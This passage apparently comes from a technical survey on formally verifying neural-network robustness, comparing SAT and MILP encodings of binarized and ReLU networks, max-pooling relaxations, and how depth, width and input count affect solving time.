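| Sparse and stable | 95.9% | 32,000 | 42,000 |
| Sparse with ℓ1 penalty | 96.0% | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Sparse and stable with ℓ1 penalty | 95.2% | 20,000 | 11,000 |

The solver ran out of time or, more often, memory on the dense networks. On the others, it settled at least 95% of the images within 100 seconds in all but one setting. The stability term made the solver three to six times faster. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, sparsity also raised accuracy from 82.1% to 84.1%.

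However, the stability term can make a network less robust. At 5 grey levels, the solver found adversarial examples for 13 of 100 MNIST images on the sparse network with the ℓ1 penalty, and for 43 after the stability term was added. Narodytska and colleagues did not test CIFAR-10 or real-valued networks.

The Boolean formula can also be used to estimate how many of the allowed changes fool the network, not just whether any do. For images with at least one adversarial example, a counting tool produced an estimate within ten minutes about 80% of the time.

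### A solver that counts, and training for small counts

Jia and Rinard modified the SAT solver MiniSat to handle "at least k of n" constraints directly. Their version, MiniSatCS, counts the true and false literals of each neuron, so it needs no running-count variables.

They also changed the training in two ways. First, they gave each weight a separate on-off switch to learn, because setting small weights to zero leaves convolutional layers much denser than fully connected ones. The switches spread the zeros more evenly. Second, they penalised neurons that allow more than 5 false literals. For example, "at least three of five literals are true" is the same as "at most two are false", so it allows two. A neuron that allows no false literals is a simple "and". If it allows two, the solver can determine the output as soon as it finds three false literals.

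Jia and Rinard compared binarized networks with real-valued ones using figures that Xiao and colleagues published in 2019 for ReLU networks with the same layers, trained to have many stable neurons. Natural accuracy is the share of test images classified correctly, and certified accuracy is the share classified correctly and proved robust. Each cell gives the binarized network's result first and the real-valued network's second.

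| Task | Network | Total time (s) | Certified accuracy (%) | Natural accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Small | 0.016 / 5.5 | 89.3 / 94.3 | 97.4 / 98.7 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Large | 0.11 / 157 | 91.7 / 95.6 | 97.5 / 99.0 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Small | 0.015 / 7.1 | 66.4 / 80.7 | 94.3 / 97.3 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Large | 0.12 / 204 | 77.6 / 59.6 | 96.4 / 97.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Small | 0.027 / 66 | 26.1 / 45.9 | 46.6 / 61.1 |
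| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Large | 0.18 / 366 | 30.5 / 41.4 | 47.4 / 61.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Small | 0.033 / 61 | 18.9 / 20.3 | 37.8 / 40.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Large | 0.18 / 422 | 22.6 / 19.8 | 35.0 / 42.8 |

The binarized networks were 338 to 2,441 times faster to verify. Jia and Rinard did not rerun the real-valued networks, so differences in hardware could account for some of the speedup, but not for factors this large.

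The claim of "comparable" certified accuracy in most cases is generous. The binarized network had lower certified accuracy in six of the eight rows, by as much as 20 points. In the other two rows, the real-valued verifier ran out of time on 24.1% and 5.4% of the images, which count as not certified. If most of those images are robust, the real-valued networks would have higher certified accuracy there too, given enough time. The binarized network's natural accuracy was lower in every row, by 1 to 3 points on MNIST and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

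### Does the speed come from binarization?

Sparsity, rather than binarization, might explain why the binarized networks in the table are faster to verify, since 85% to 98% of their weights are zero. Size can't explain the gap, because the two kinds of network have the same layers.

Neither binarization nor sparsity alone is enough for fast verification. The dense networks of Narodytska and colleagues show this for binarization. Jia and Rinard timed verification on pairs of binarized networks with similar shares of zero weights, using 40 images per network and a limit of one hour per image. The last column of each pair's second row shows how much natural accuracy the faster network lost.

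| Network | Training | Zero weights | Mean solving time (s) | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | Small weights set to zero | 81% | 756 | 97.6% |
| MNIST, small | Learned switches | 84% | 0.002 | 97.4% |
| MNIST, large | Learned switches | 82% | 2,443 | 98.9% |
| MNIST, large | Learned switches, count penalty | 87% | 0.005 | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10, large | Learned switches | 88% | 206 | 53.9% |
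| CIFAR-10, large | Learned switches, count penalty | 90% | 0.009 | 35.2% |

For the small network, the location of the zeros affected verification speed. Only 16% of the first layer's weights were zero in the slow version, compared with 91% in the fast one. For the large MNIST network, the penalty reduced the average number of false literals that a neuron allows from 148 to 2.7. Without the penalty, the solver left 65% of the images unsettled after an hour, although the network was binarized and 82% sparse. For the real-valued network of the same shape, only 24.1% were unsettled after two minutes.

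The specialised solver mattered less than the training. On the large MNIST network with the count penalty, MiniSatCS took 0.005 seconds per image, while three general solvers took between 0.09 and 0.53 seconds. All three were still far faster than the 37 seconds of solving time alone for the real-valued network.

Unlike sparsity, binarization lets a verifier reuse most of the encoding for every image, because the thresholds come straight from the weights. A ReLU verifier usually needs new bounds for each image. For the large MNIST network at ε = 0.1, building the encoding took 156.7 of the 157 seconds needed to verify the real-valued network. The binarized network was about 1,400 times faster in total time, but about 109 times faster in solving time alone.

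Jia and Rinard also round each MNIST pixel to a multiple of 0.61 before the first layer, which complicates the comparison further. A black pixel that brightens by 0.3 still rounds to black, so at ε = 0.3 an attacker gains nothing by changing the black background that fills most of an MNIST image. On CIFAR-10 they round to multiples of 0.064, a step just wide enough that a change of up to 8/255 in either direction leaves at most two possible rounded values for each colour of a pixel. Rounding the input this way would probably make a real-valued network easier to verify too.

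The real-valued networks didn't have the same rounding or sparsity as the binarized ones, so the table can't separate the effects of rounding and sparsity from that of binarization. A fair test would compare the binarized network with a ReLU network trained with the same input rounding and the same share of zero weights in each layer, at equal natural accuracy.

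## Max pooling, average pooling and strided convolution

Most convolutional networks shrink the image from layer to layer, so that later layers have fewer neurons and each neuron covers more of the image. Some ways of shrinking it are linear and others are not, so this choice also affects the number of binary variables. Average pooling and max pooling divide each channel into small windows, usually 2 × 2, and replace each window with its average or largest value. Strided convolution skips positions as it moves a filter across the image.

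### Two linear ways to shrink an image

Average pooling over a window with values x1 to x4 computes

y = (x1 + x2 + x3 + x4)/4.

An ordinary convolution computes a weighted sum of nearby pixels at every position. With a stride of 2, the filter moves two pixels at a time in each direction and computes a quarter as many sums, but each sum is still linear. Average pooling over 2×2 windows is a strided convolution with all weights fixed at 1/4 and each channel handled separately. An exact encoding can therefore include both operations unchanged as linear equations, with no added binary variables.

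A strided convolution uses fewer ReLUs than an unstrided convolution followed by pooling. Suppose a layer applies 16 filters to a 28 × 28 image, with enough padding for each filter to give one output per pixel at stride 1. Without a larger stride, the layer has 12,544 ReLUs, and pooling then reduces their outputs to 3,136 values. With a stride of 2, the layer has only 3,136 ReLUs.

| Design | ReLUs | Binary variables for pooling | Most binary variables in total |
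|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, ReLU, max pooling (one binary per input) | 12,544 | 12,544 | 25,088 |
| Convolution, ReLU, max pooling (pairwise maxima) | 12,544 | 9,408 | 21,952 |
| Convolution, ReLU, average pooling | 12,544 | 0 | 12,544 |
| Convolution with stride 2, ReLU | 3,136 | 0 | 3,136 |

These totals are upper limits because stable neurons need no binary variables. The strided layer also computes less, but if a designer doubled its filters to compensate, it would still have only 6,272 ReLUs.

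Neither max pooling nor average pooling makes interval bounds wider. After average pooling, the width of the interval is the average of the input widths. After max pooling, the interval runs from the largest lower bound to the largest upper bound, which is never wider than the widest input interval. A strided convolution can widen the bounds, like other layers with learned weights.

### One binary variable per input

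Let y be the maximum of k inputs x_i with bounds l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i. Tjeng and colleagues use one binary variable a_i for each input, which is 1 if the encoding selects that input as the largest:

- y ≥ x_i for every i
- y ≤ x_i + (1 − a_i)·(U_i − l_i) for every i, where U_i is the largest upper bound among the other inputs
- a_1 + … + a_k = 1

If a_i = 1, the first two lines force y = x_i, and the first line also forces x_i to be at least as large as every other input. If a_i = 0, the second line allows y to be as high as x_i + U_i − l_i. This bound is at least U_i, and y then equals one of the other inputs, so the constraint has no effect. If two inputs tie for the maximum, either can be selected.

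Bunel and colleagues give a similar encoding that uses the largest upper bound of all the inputs, including x_i. This changes the constant only for the input with the highest upper bound. If x1 ranges from 0 to 10 and the others from 0 to 1, the constant for x1 is 1 in the first encoding and 10 in theirs.

An input whose upper bound is no higher than another input's lower bound can be dropped, because the other input is always at least as large. For example, a window might have these bounds:

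- x1: 0.6 to 0.9
- x2: 0 to 0.7
- x3: 0.1 to 0.5
- x4: 0 to 0.2

The input x1 is always at least 0.6, so x3 and x4 drop out. The two remaining binary variables add up to 1, so one determines the other. If x2 had an upper bound of 0.6 or less, it would drop out too, leaving y = x1 and no binary variables.

This rule helps most after a ReLU layer. A stably inactive ReLU always outputs 0 and no ReLU outputs less, so it can be dropped from its pooling window unless all four inputs are stably inactive, in which case y = 0. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier also saves time by no longer tightening an input's bounds once that input has been dropped. The same rule eliminated incorrect digits in the earlier table of MNIST timings, because a classifier also chooses its label by taking a maximum, over its final scores.

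### Building the maximum from pairs

The alternative is to take the maximum of two inputs at a time:

max(x1, x2, x3, x4) = max(max(x1, x2), max(x3, x4)).

Each pair needs one ReLU, as with the maxout neurons described earlier, so k inputs need k − 1 binary variables. Bunel and colleagues write a pair as

max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − l_2) + l_2.

The second ReLU is always active because x2 is never below l_2, so it needs no binary variable. It carries x2 through the ReLU layer unchanged, so a verifier that accepts only linear layers and ReLUs can handle max pooling.

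As with maxout neurons, the triangle relaxation can then allow a maximum larger than both inputs, such as 1.5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The simplest remedy is to keep the original window's upper bound, y ≤ 1.

A multi-neuron relaxation constrains the outputs of several ReLUs together. For the maximum of two inputs between 0 and 1, computed as ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2), it would include the constraint ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) ≤ 1. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that such relaxations give exact bounds for the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1. It also proves that every continuous piecewise-linear function can be written as a ReLU network that these relaxations bound exactly, which is impossible for relaxations that treat each ReLU separately. These results do not directly provide a practical algorithm.

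### Four inputs, all equal to 0

Suppose four inputs each have bounds 0 and 1, and the linear program sets all four to 0. The true maximum is 0. The convex hull also allows only 0, because this point is a corner of the input box.

With one binary variable per input, the upper limits on y are 1 − a_1, 1 − a_2, 1 − a_3 and 1 − a_4. The relaxation can set all four variables to ¼, which allows y = 0.75. With k inputs, the error is 1 − 1/k, so it grows with the window size.

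For a pair with values p and q, each between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation lets their maximum be as high as (p + q + 1)/2. When all four inputs are 0, the two first-round pairs can each reach 0.5, so the last pair can have p = q = 0.5 and reach 1. Comparing the inputs one after another gives a slightly smaller error, because the upper bounds are 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875.

| Relaxation | Binary variables | Highest output allowed |
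|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 4 | 0 |
| One binary per input | 4 | 0.75 |
| Pairwise maxima, one after another | 3 | 0.875 |
| Pairwise maxima, as a tree | 3 | 1 |

The tree uses one fewer binary variable than the direct encoding, but the saving is smaller than it looks. The direct encoding's four variables add up to 1, so three of them determine the fourth and only four combinations are possible, compared with eight for the tree's three variables.

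### Why the looser encoding can be faster

The direct encoding has fewer combinations and a tighter relaxation than the tree, but it doesn't always lead to a smaller search. Suppose the solver must prove that y is at most some threshold, and other constraints in the network hold all four inputs at 0 although their computed bounds are still 0 and 1.

In the direct encoding, setting a_1 = 1 settles the branch, since y = x1 = 0. Setting a_1 = 0 rules out only one of the four inputs, and the bound falls from 0.75 to 0.67. Ruling out a second input lowers it to 0.5. In the tree, the solver can split on the last comparison first. In both branches, y then equals the maximum of a single pair, so the bound falls from 1 to 0.5.

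| Threshold to prove | Nodes, one binary per input | Nodes, tree of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 7 |

The tree loses this advantage if the solver splits on a first-round pair before the last comparison, because the bound then falls only to 0.75. The direct encoding can match the tree if the solver splits on the sum a_1 + a_2, which leaves two inputs in each branch.

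Bunel and colleagues saw improved performance in their MNIST robustness tests when they replaced the maximum over the output labels with ReLUs, but they give no figures. This isn't direct evidence about pooling layers. They used the ReLU version for every method except the MILP solver, which kept the direct encoding. One likely reason for the improvement is that their best branching rule for large networks ranks ReLUs by how much splitting each would improve the bound. Once the maximum consists of ReLUs, the rule can rank its comparisons along with the network's other ReLUs.

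Exact solvers can verify properties of small networks with max pooling. One of Bunel and colleagues' test sets has 500 properties of a network that predicts vehicle collisions. The network has 40 hidden units, a max-pooling layer and 19 more hidden units. Most solvers proved or disproved all the properties within about 10 seconds.

### The convex hull of a pooling window

Anderson and colleagues extended their ReLU inequalities to the maximum of several affine functions. For a pooling window, the result has a simple derivation. Split y into parts s_i, where s_i equals x_i if input i is selected and 0 otherwise. Each part has two upper limits: u_i·a_i, and x_i − l_i·(1 − a_i). Therefore

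y ≤ Σ min(u_i·a_i, x_i − l_i·(1 − a_i)).

As with the ReLU, choosing one of the two limits for each input gives 2^k linear inequalities. A 2 × 2 window has 16 inequalities, few enough to write out in full. In the example with four zeros, the second limit is 0 for every input, so the inequalities give the correct bound of 0.

Choosing the second limit for every input gives

y ≤ Σ (x_i − l_i) + Σ l_i·a_i.

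The second sum is at most the largest lower bound. Replacing the sum with that bound gives a slightly weaker inequality without binary variables, which the verifier Planet uses for max pooling. This inequality is exact in the four-zero example, but if all four inputs are 1, it allows y = 4, so the upper limit y ≤ 1 is also necessary.

The encoding is sharp, and remains so as the solver fixes binary variables, but with more than two inputs it may not be ideal. It also treats the window's inputs as independent. Neighbouring outputs of a convolution are usually dependent, because two 3 × 3 filter positions one pixel apart share six of their nine pixels. Anderson and colleagues' version can account for this overlap by expressing each input as an affine function of the previous layer and bounding the differences directly. Suppose a filter adds two neighbouring pixels, each between 0 and 1, so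 two of its outputs are p1 + p2 and p2 + p3. Bounding the outputs separately gives a largest difference of 2, but the difference is p1 − p3, which is at most 1, so bounding it directly halves the big-M constant.

This approach also covers a ReLU layer before the pooling, because

max(ReLU(z1), …, ReLU(z4)) = max(0, z1, z2, z3, z4).

The right-hand side is the maximum of five affine functions, one of them constant. Encoding it takes five binary variables that sum to 1, instead of four for the ReLUs and four for the pooling. In the example with 16 filters, this would reduce the limit from 25,088 binary variables to 15,680, or to 12,544 after using the sum to eliminate one variable per window. The number of cases per window falls from 64 to 5.

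Anderson and colleagues did not test any of this on max pooling, because their test networks shrink the image with strided convolutions. The effect on solving time is therefore unknown. The constants still depend on good bounds for the earlier layers.

### One line above and one line below

Verifiers that work like GenBaB, with one line above each activation and one below, need a similar pair of linear bounds for max pooling. For this purpose, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, propose a method called MaxLin. Let i be the input with the highest upper bound and j the one with the second highest. If l_i ≥ u_j, input i is always the largest and y = x_i. Otherwise MaxLin uses

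y ≤ u_j + (x_i − l_i)·(u_i − u_j)/(u_i − l_i).

The lower bound on y is the input whose interval has the highest midpoint.

No linear upper bound can have a lower average over the input box than MaxLin's. The average of a linear function over a box is its value at the centre, which lies halfway between any two opposite corners. At one corner, x_i is at its upper bound and the other inputs are at their lower bounds, so the maximum is u_i. At the opposite corner these are reversed, and the maximum is u_j. Any valid linear upper bound must therefore be at least (u_i + u_j)/2 at the centre, and MaxLin's bound equals this value there.

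An upper bound with a low average can still be loose at a particular point. In the example with four zeros, MaxLin gives y ≤ 1, which is looser than the relaxed direct encoding, while Planet's inequality gives y ≤ 0. At the centre of the box, where every input is 0.5, MaxLin gives 1 and Planet's inequality gives 2. A linear program can use both inequalities at once, but a method that passes a single line back through the network can use only one.

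The MaxLin experiments show how much this choice matters. For each network, the experiments used binary search to find the largest change ε per pixel that each method could prove safe, averaged over ten images. The methods differed only in their bounds for max pooling. CNN-Cert is an older verifier, and Ti-Lin (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022, *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*) is designed to give the tightest linear bounds on the pooling function alone.

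| Network | CNN-Cert | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers | 0.0129 | 0.0182 | 0.0271 |
| MNIST, LeNet with ReLU | 0.0120 | 0.0186 | 0.0209 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.00115 | 0.00146 | 0.00169 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7 layers | 0.00077 | 0.00123 | 0.00128 |

On the first network, changing only the bounds for pooling more than doubled the proven ε. All three methods had similar running times, which reached about three hours per image on the Tiny ImageNet network (703,512 neurons). MaxLin's advantage over Ti-Lin ranged from 4% to 49% when every pixel could change by up to ε. In a separate comparison, 3DCertify, a slower method, did 1.4% better than MaxLin on one sigmoid network and worse on the other ten.

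MaxLin also outperformed two branch-and-bound tools, MN-BaB and α,β-CROWN, on a CIFAR-10 network with max pooling. Its certified accuracy was up to 9.1% higher than theirs, and it ran up to 14 times faster than MN-BaB and up to 96 times faster than α,β-CROWN. The two tools presumably ran out of time or never split the pooling windows, since a completed exact search would have proved at least as many images robust. A search that splits only the ReLUs is not exact for a network with max pooling, because the error in the pooling relaxation remains.

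This test changed the images by less than a third of one grey level, with ε between 0.0007 and 0.0011. Xiao and colleagues describe the network as having low accuracy and low robustness, so the small values of ε can't be attributed to max pooling alone.

Some networks take a maximum over far more than four inputs. PointNet classifies an object from a set of points on its surface and takes the maximum over all of them. When each point could move by 0.005, MaxLin certified 74% of objects for a network with 16 points, 48% with 64 and 4.5% with 256. The larger networks also have more inputs that can change, so the size of the maximum may explain only part of the decline. An exact solver would face a similar problem, since for 256 inputs between 0 and 1, the relaxed direct encoding allows an output as high as 0.996 when every input is 0 and the true maximum is 0.

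### What a designer gives up

Replacing max pooling with average pooling removes the binary variables for pooling but keeps all the ReLUs before the pooling layer. Using strided convolution instead also removes most of those ReLUs, so it should help exact solvers more.

Replacing max pooling with average pooling or strided convolution changes what the network can detect. If a filter's outputs in a window are 1, 0, 0 and 0, max pooling returns 1 and average pooling returns 0.25. A strided convolution might skip the position where the output was 1. Retraining can compensate, for example by adjusting the filters or adding more, but extra filters bring back some of the ReLUs that the replacement removed.

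Strided networks can be accurate on easy tasks. The small MNIST network of Anderson and colleagues has two convolutional layers with a stride of 2, and only the first is followed by ReLUs. It reached 97.2% accuracy with normal training and 98.0% with the ℓ1 penalty. These figures don't show how much accuracy is lost by replacing max pooling with strided convolution, because there was no max-pooled version to compare with. MNIST is also too easy for its results to predict the loss on CIFAR-10 or larger photographs.

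The MaxLin experiments hold the network fixed and vary the bounds, so they don't compare kinds of pooling either. A fair comparison would train max-pooled, average-pooled and strided versions of one network with the same method, and report natural accuracy, certified accuracy and solving time for each. It should also include a strided version with extra filters, because with the same number of filters the strided network has fewer neurons, which gives it an advantage in verification.

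## Depth, width and the number of inputs

The number of ReLUs alone does not determine how long a proof takes. Each ReLU has two states, so k ReLUs give 2^k combinations, which is the usual argument that smaller networks are faster to verify. But often most of these combinations cannot occur, and good bounds let a solver skip many of those that can. A large network may also have fewer unstable ReLUs than a small one.

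### Counting the possible cases

Take a layer of 50 ReLUs that reads two inputs directly. Each ReLU switches state where its pre-activation is 0, which is a straight line in the plane of the two inputs. The 50 lines cut the plane into linear regions, and no ReLU changes state inside a region. A new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the k-th line passes through at most k existing regions and cuts each in two. The number of regions is therefore at most

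1 + (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,276.

No input produces any of the other on-off patterns, although there are 2^50 patterns in total, or about 10^15.

With d inputs, the lines become flat surfaces of d − 1 dimensions. The maximum number of regions for n ReLUs is C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d), where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n.

| Inputs | Most regions for 50 ReLUs in one layer |
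|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 |
| 10 | about 1.3 × 10^10 |
| 50 or more | 2^50, about 1.1 × 10^15 |

Branch and bound benefits from this without any special code. Fixing the state of a ReLU in the first layer adds a linear constraint on the inputs, so the linear program has no solution when no input matches the fixed states. If no three of the 50 lines meet at a point, a search that splits the ReLUs in a fixed order visits at most 41,751 nodes, even if its bounds never prune a node. The full tree has about 2 × 10^15 nodes.

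An image classifier with 784 pixels gets no such help, because it has more inputs than most layers need to reach every pattern.

### Depth multiplies the pieces

In the earlier chain, each layer computes 2|z| − 1 with two ReLUs. This folds the interval from −1 to 1 in half and stretches it back to its full length, so every layer doubles the number of linear pieces. Ten layers make 1,024 pieces with 20 ReLUs, while a single layer of 20 ReLUs over one input can make at most 21.

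In a general network, each layer can divide every region from the previous layers, so the maximum number of regions multiplies from layer to layer. Grimstad and Andersson cite an upper bound that grows as W^(L·d) for L hidden layers of width W and d inputs. This bound is exponential in depth, but a trained network may have far fewer regions.

A network with many pieces can still be easy to verify. The chain has 1,024 pieces, but the linear programs that tighten bounds find its exact range at every depth, so proving that its output never exceeds 1 takes no branching. When the bounds are too loose to prove a property, the number of regions limits how much work remains.

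### The worst case with few inputs

With a fixed number of inputs and a fixed number of hidden layers, the number of regions grows at most polynomially with the width. Solving one linear program per region answers any query, so verification takes polynomial time. This guarantee has little practical value for the aircraft-collision networks of Katz and colleagues, which have five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs, because it only lowers the maximum number of cases from about 10^90 to about 10^38.

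If the depth can grow, one input is enough to make the problem NP-hard. To see why, let x lie between −1 and 1 in the chain, and call the successive values z1 = x, z2, …, zn. Every combination of signs occurs for some x. With n = 2, for example:

- x = −3/4 gives z1 negative and z2 positive
- x = −1/4 gives both negative
- x = 1/4 gives z1 positive and z2 negative
- x = 3/4 gives both positive

One number can therefore encode n true-or-false choices. For each combination of signs, some x with those signs makes the steep clipped ReLU min(1, max(0, ½ + 2^(n−1)·z_i)) equal 0 or 1 for every z_i. The rest of the network can follow the 3-SAT construction described earlier, including Sälzer and Lange's method for excluding values between 0 and 1. The output can then reach the number of clauses if and only if the formula has a solution.

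The network can also be narrow, with about ten neurons per layer, if it carries x along and recomputes the signs for one clause at a time. Its depth then grows with the size of the formula. The table gives the worst case for ReLU networks under different limits.

| Fixed | Free to grow | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of unstable ReLUs | Everything else | Polynomial time |
| Inputs and hidden layers | Width | Polynomial time |
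| One input, about ten neurons per layer | Depth | NP-hard |
| One hidden layer | Inputs and width | NP-hard |

Smooth activations behave similarly, since the hardness result of Bournez and colleagues for verification with a tolerance needs only six neurons per layer.

### Deep networks with fewer parameters

Grimstad and Andersson give a reason to prefer deep networks, which is that they can produce as many linear pieces as shallow ones while using fewer parameters, and smaller networks are usually faster to solve. They tested this on an oil-field problem by building two versions of its well and pipeline networks, with the same number of ReLUs arranged in different shapes.

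| Network | Hidden layers | ReLUs | Parameters | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well, shallow | 2 of 20 | 40 | 481 | 0.73% |
| Well, deep | 4 of 10 | 40 | 361 | 0.48% |
| Pipeline, shallow | 2 of 50 | 100 | 2,851 | 0.30% |
| Pipeline, deep | 5 of 20 | 100 | 1,801 | 0.42% |

The deep versions need 25% and 37% fewer parameters for similar accuracy. They can also have many more regions. With four inputs, the pipeline network can have at most about 6 × 10^10 regions in its shallow form and 9 × 10^18 in its deep form.

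However, the bounds are much looser in the deep version. The next table gives the average width of the pre-activation bounds in each layer, summed over the layers of the pipeline networks, and the seconds needed to compute the bounds. All figures are averages over the two pipelines. Each MILP in the third and fourth rows had a 60-second limit.

| How the bounds were computed | Shallow: width | Shallow: time (s) | Deep: width | Deep: time (s) |
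|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2.92 | 0.09 | 13.42 | 0.06 |
| Linear programs | 2.00 | 0.55 | 4.12 | 0.99 |
| MILPs over the earlier layers | 1.57 | 8.9 | 2.45 | 109 |
| The same, with later layers relaxed | 1.52 | 55 | 2.38 | 135 |
| MILPs over the whole network | 1.12 | 306 | 0.66 | 5,080 |

Interval arithmetic gives bounds about 1.9 times as wide as those from the MILPs over the earlier layers for the shallow networks, and 5.5 times as wide for the deep networks. The bounds in the last row are even tighter, partly because the problem fixes the pressure at the end of each pipeline and only the full encoding makes much use of that constraint.

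In the fourth row, the solver treats only the ReLUs in earlier layers exactly, with binary variables, and uses the triangle relaxation for the rest. The bounds are valid, but here the relaxed layers passed back almost none of the information from the pipeline's outlet. Adding these layers took six times as long on the shallow networks and tightened the bounds by only 3%.

Both versions had 536 binary variables, but the deep one was slower to solve because its bounds were looser. With each MILP over the whole network capped at 60 seconds, computing the bounds took 613 seconds for the shallow version and solving the final problem took 20. The deep version took 3,543 and 57 seconds, nearly six times as long in total. Grimstad and Andersson suggest that the constraints in a deeper network link more of the variables together, which helps with modelling but makes optimisation harder.

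This comparison covers one application and two shapes for each kind of network. The deep and shallow networks also compute slightly different functions, since the best production plan found with the deep ones was 1.4% higher. Plate and colleagues also found that solve time rose with depth, although moderate regularisation removed most of this effect.

### Changing one design parameter at a time

Bunel and colleagues built a test set called PCAMNIST to separate the effects of size and shape. Each network decides whether an MNIST digit is odd or even. Its inputs are the image's first few principal components instead of its pixels. These components measure the image along the directions in which the training images vary most, and the number used can be chosen freely.

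The base network has 10 inputs and 4 layers of 25 ReLUs. The property to prove is that the score for "odd" never exceeds the score for "even" by more than a chosen amount. Changing that amount changes the margin by which the property is true or false. In the base case, it is true by a margin of 1,000. The other cases each change the number of inputs, the width, the depth or the margin, for 27 cases in total.

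The networks' test accuracy shows what each choice was worth on this task.

| Parameter changed | Values | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 / 10 / 25 / 100 / 784 | 87.3 / 96.1 / 98.7 / 98.8 / 98.6 |
| ReLUs per layer | 10 / 15 / 25 / 50 / 100 | 95.8 / 95.8 / 96.1 / 96.0 / 95.8 |
| Layers | 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 / 6 / 7 | 95.7 / 96.1 / 96.1 / 95.9 / 95.2 / 96.1 |

Solving time rose with the number of inputs and with the width for nearly all the solvers, which suggests to Bunel and colleagues that some properties are inherently hard, not just hard for a particular solver. They attribute the effect of width to the larger number of non-linear units. Properties with small margins, whether true or false, were much harder than those with large margins. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, reports that no method solved more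 than half of the cases within the two-hour limit.

Networks with 10 and 100 ReLUs per layer were equally accurate at predicting whether a digit is odd, so a designer could have chosen the narrower one. Adding inputs improved accuracy, but only up to about 25 inputs. This task is easy, and extra width might help more on a harder one.

The paper's discussion of its results covers inputs, width and margin but not depth. Its closest evidence on depth concerns bounds. A MILP solver was much slower with interval bounds than with linear-programming bounds on the aircraft-collision networks, which are deeper than the networks for predicting vehicle collisions. Recomputing the bounds on a smaller input region also tightened the relaxation more on the deeper of two networks. Both observations agree with Grimstad and Andersson's results, but the networks compared differ in more than depth.

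The width experiment also has a weakness. It kept the margin at 1,000 at every width, but the size of a network's scores may change with its width, so the same margin could be large relative to one network's scores and small relative to another's. Bunel and colleagues warn against generalising from 27 cases.

### The cost of each linear program

Each node of the search also takes more computation in a wider network. Bunel and colleagues verified two versions of an MNIST network that has two convolutional layers and a dense layer before the output. The smaller version has a quarter as many filters and half as many neurons in the dense layer.

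| | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | 1,226 | 4,804 |
| Weights in the encoding, roughly | 58,000 | 609,000 |
| Time for one linear program | 0.17 s | more than 2 s |
| Linear programs in one hour | about 21,000 | fewer than 1,800 |

With four times as many ReLUs, each linear program took at least twelve times as long to solve. One likely reason is that the number of weights grew about tenfold, since the number of connections between two neighbouring layers is proportional to the product of their widths. Counting only the encoding's variables therefore underestimates how much wider layers slow each linear program.

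A larger network also has more neurons to split on, and a poor choice can greatly enlarge the search tree. Strong branching, which tries every candidate split and keeps the best, gives small trees but takes too long when there are thousands of candidates. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a second neural network to imitate strong branching. The trained network roughly halved both the number of branches and the time on several convolutional networks, compared with the best hand-designed rule. They trained it on small networks, and it performed similarly well on larger ones.

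### The ReLUs that remain

The total number of ReLUs does not reliably indicate how hard a network is to verify. In the MNIST experiments of Tjeng and colleagues, a network with 48,064 ReLUs was about three times as fast to verify as an adversarially trained one with 4,804. More than 99% of the larger network's ReLUs were stable, and it had fewer unstable ReLUs than the smaller one.

Among stable neurons, always-inactive ReLUs leave the solver less work than always-active ones. An always-inactive ReLU disappears from the encoding along with its weights, but an always-active one leaves a linear equation that the solver must keep or substitute into the next layer.

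| Network and training | Unstable | Always active | Always inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, linear-programming bound | 312 | 30,176 | 17,576 |
| Small convolutional, linear-programming bound | 121 | 1,553 | 3,130 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial examples | 546 | 3,383 | 875 |

Training on a linear-programming bound left 65% of the small network's neurons permanently off near a typical image, compared with 18% after adversarial training. The encoding of the adversarially trained network therefore had more binary variables and more linear equations.

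Larger networks do take longer to verify when the training method is the same. Of the two networks trained on the linear-programming bound, the large one has ten times as many ReLUs and took 13 times as long at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.3, using versions trained for that ε, the large network took 99 seconds and the small one 5.1, a factor of 19. As with the small network, the verifier probably spends most of its time on the large one computing bounds, because it has more neurons to bound and each linear program is bigger. But the share of images without a proof of robustness was about 1.6 percentage points lower for the large network at both values of ε.

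The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified was a CIFAR-10 classifier with skip connections and 107,496 ReLUs. Verification at ε = 8/255 took 15 seconds per image on average, and the solver ran out of time on 0.31% of the images. But the network misclassified 73% of the unmodified test images, so the result is weak evidence about useful networks of that size.

Grimstad and Andersson reached their practical limit at about 100 ReLUs in their deep networks. They encode each network over its whole input domain instead of a small region around one image, which leaves few neurons stable. In the deep pipeline networks, interval arithmetic did not prove that any of the ReLUs were always inactive, and the MILPs over the whole network proved this for only 11% of them.

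### Splitting the inputs

A solver can branch by splitting the input region in two along one input, instead of fixing the state of a ReLU. Halving an input's range can narrow the interval of every neuron that depends on it, so several neurons may become stable at once. The solver then recomputes the bounds and continues with smaller triangle relaxations.

In the two-neuron example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) with both inputs between −1 and 1. Splitting inputs proves y ≤ 2.5 as follows:

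- Root: bound 3, still open.
  - x1 ≤ 0: bound 1.33, closed.
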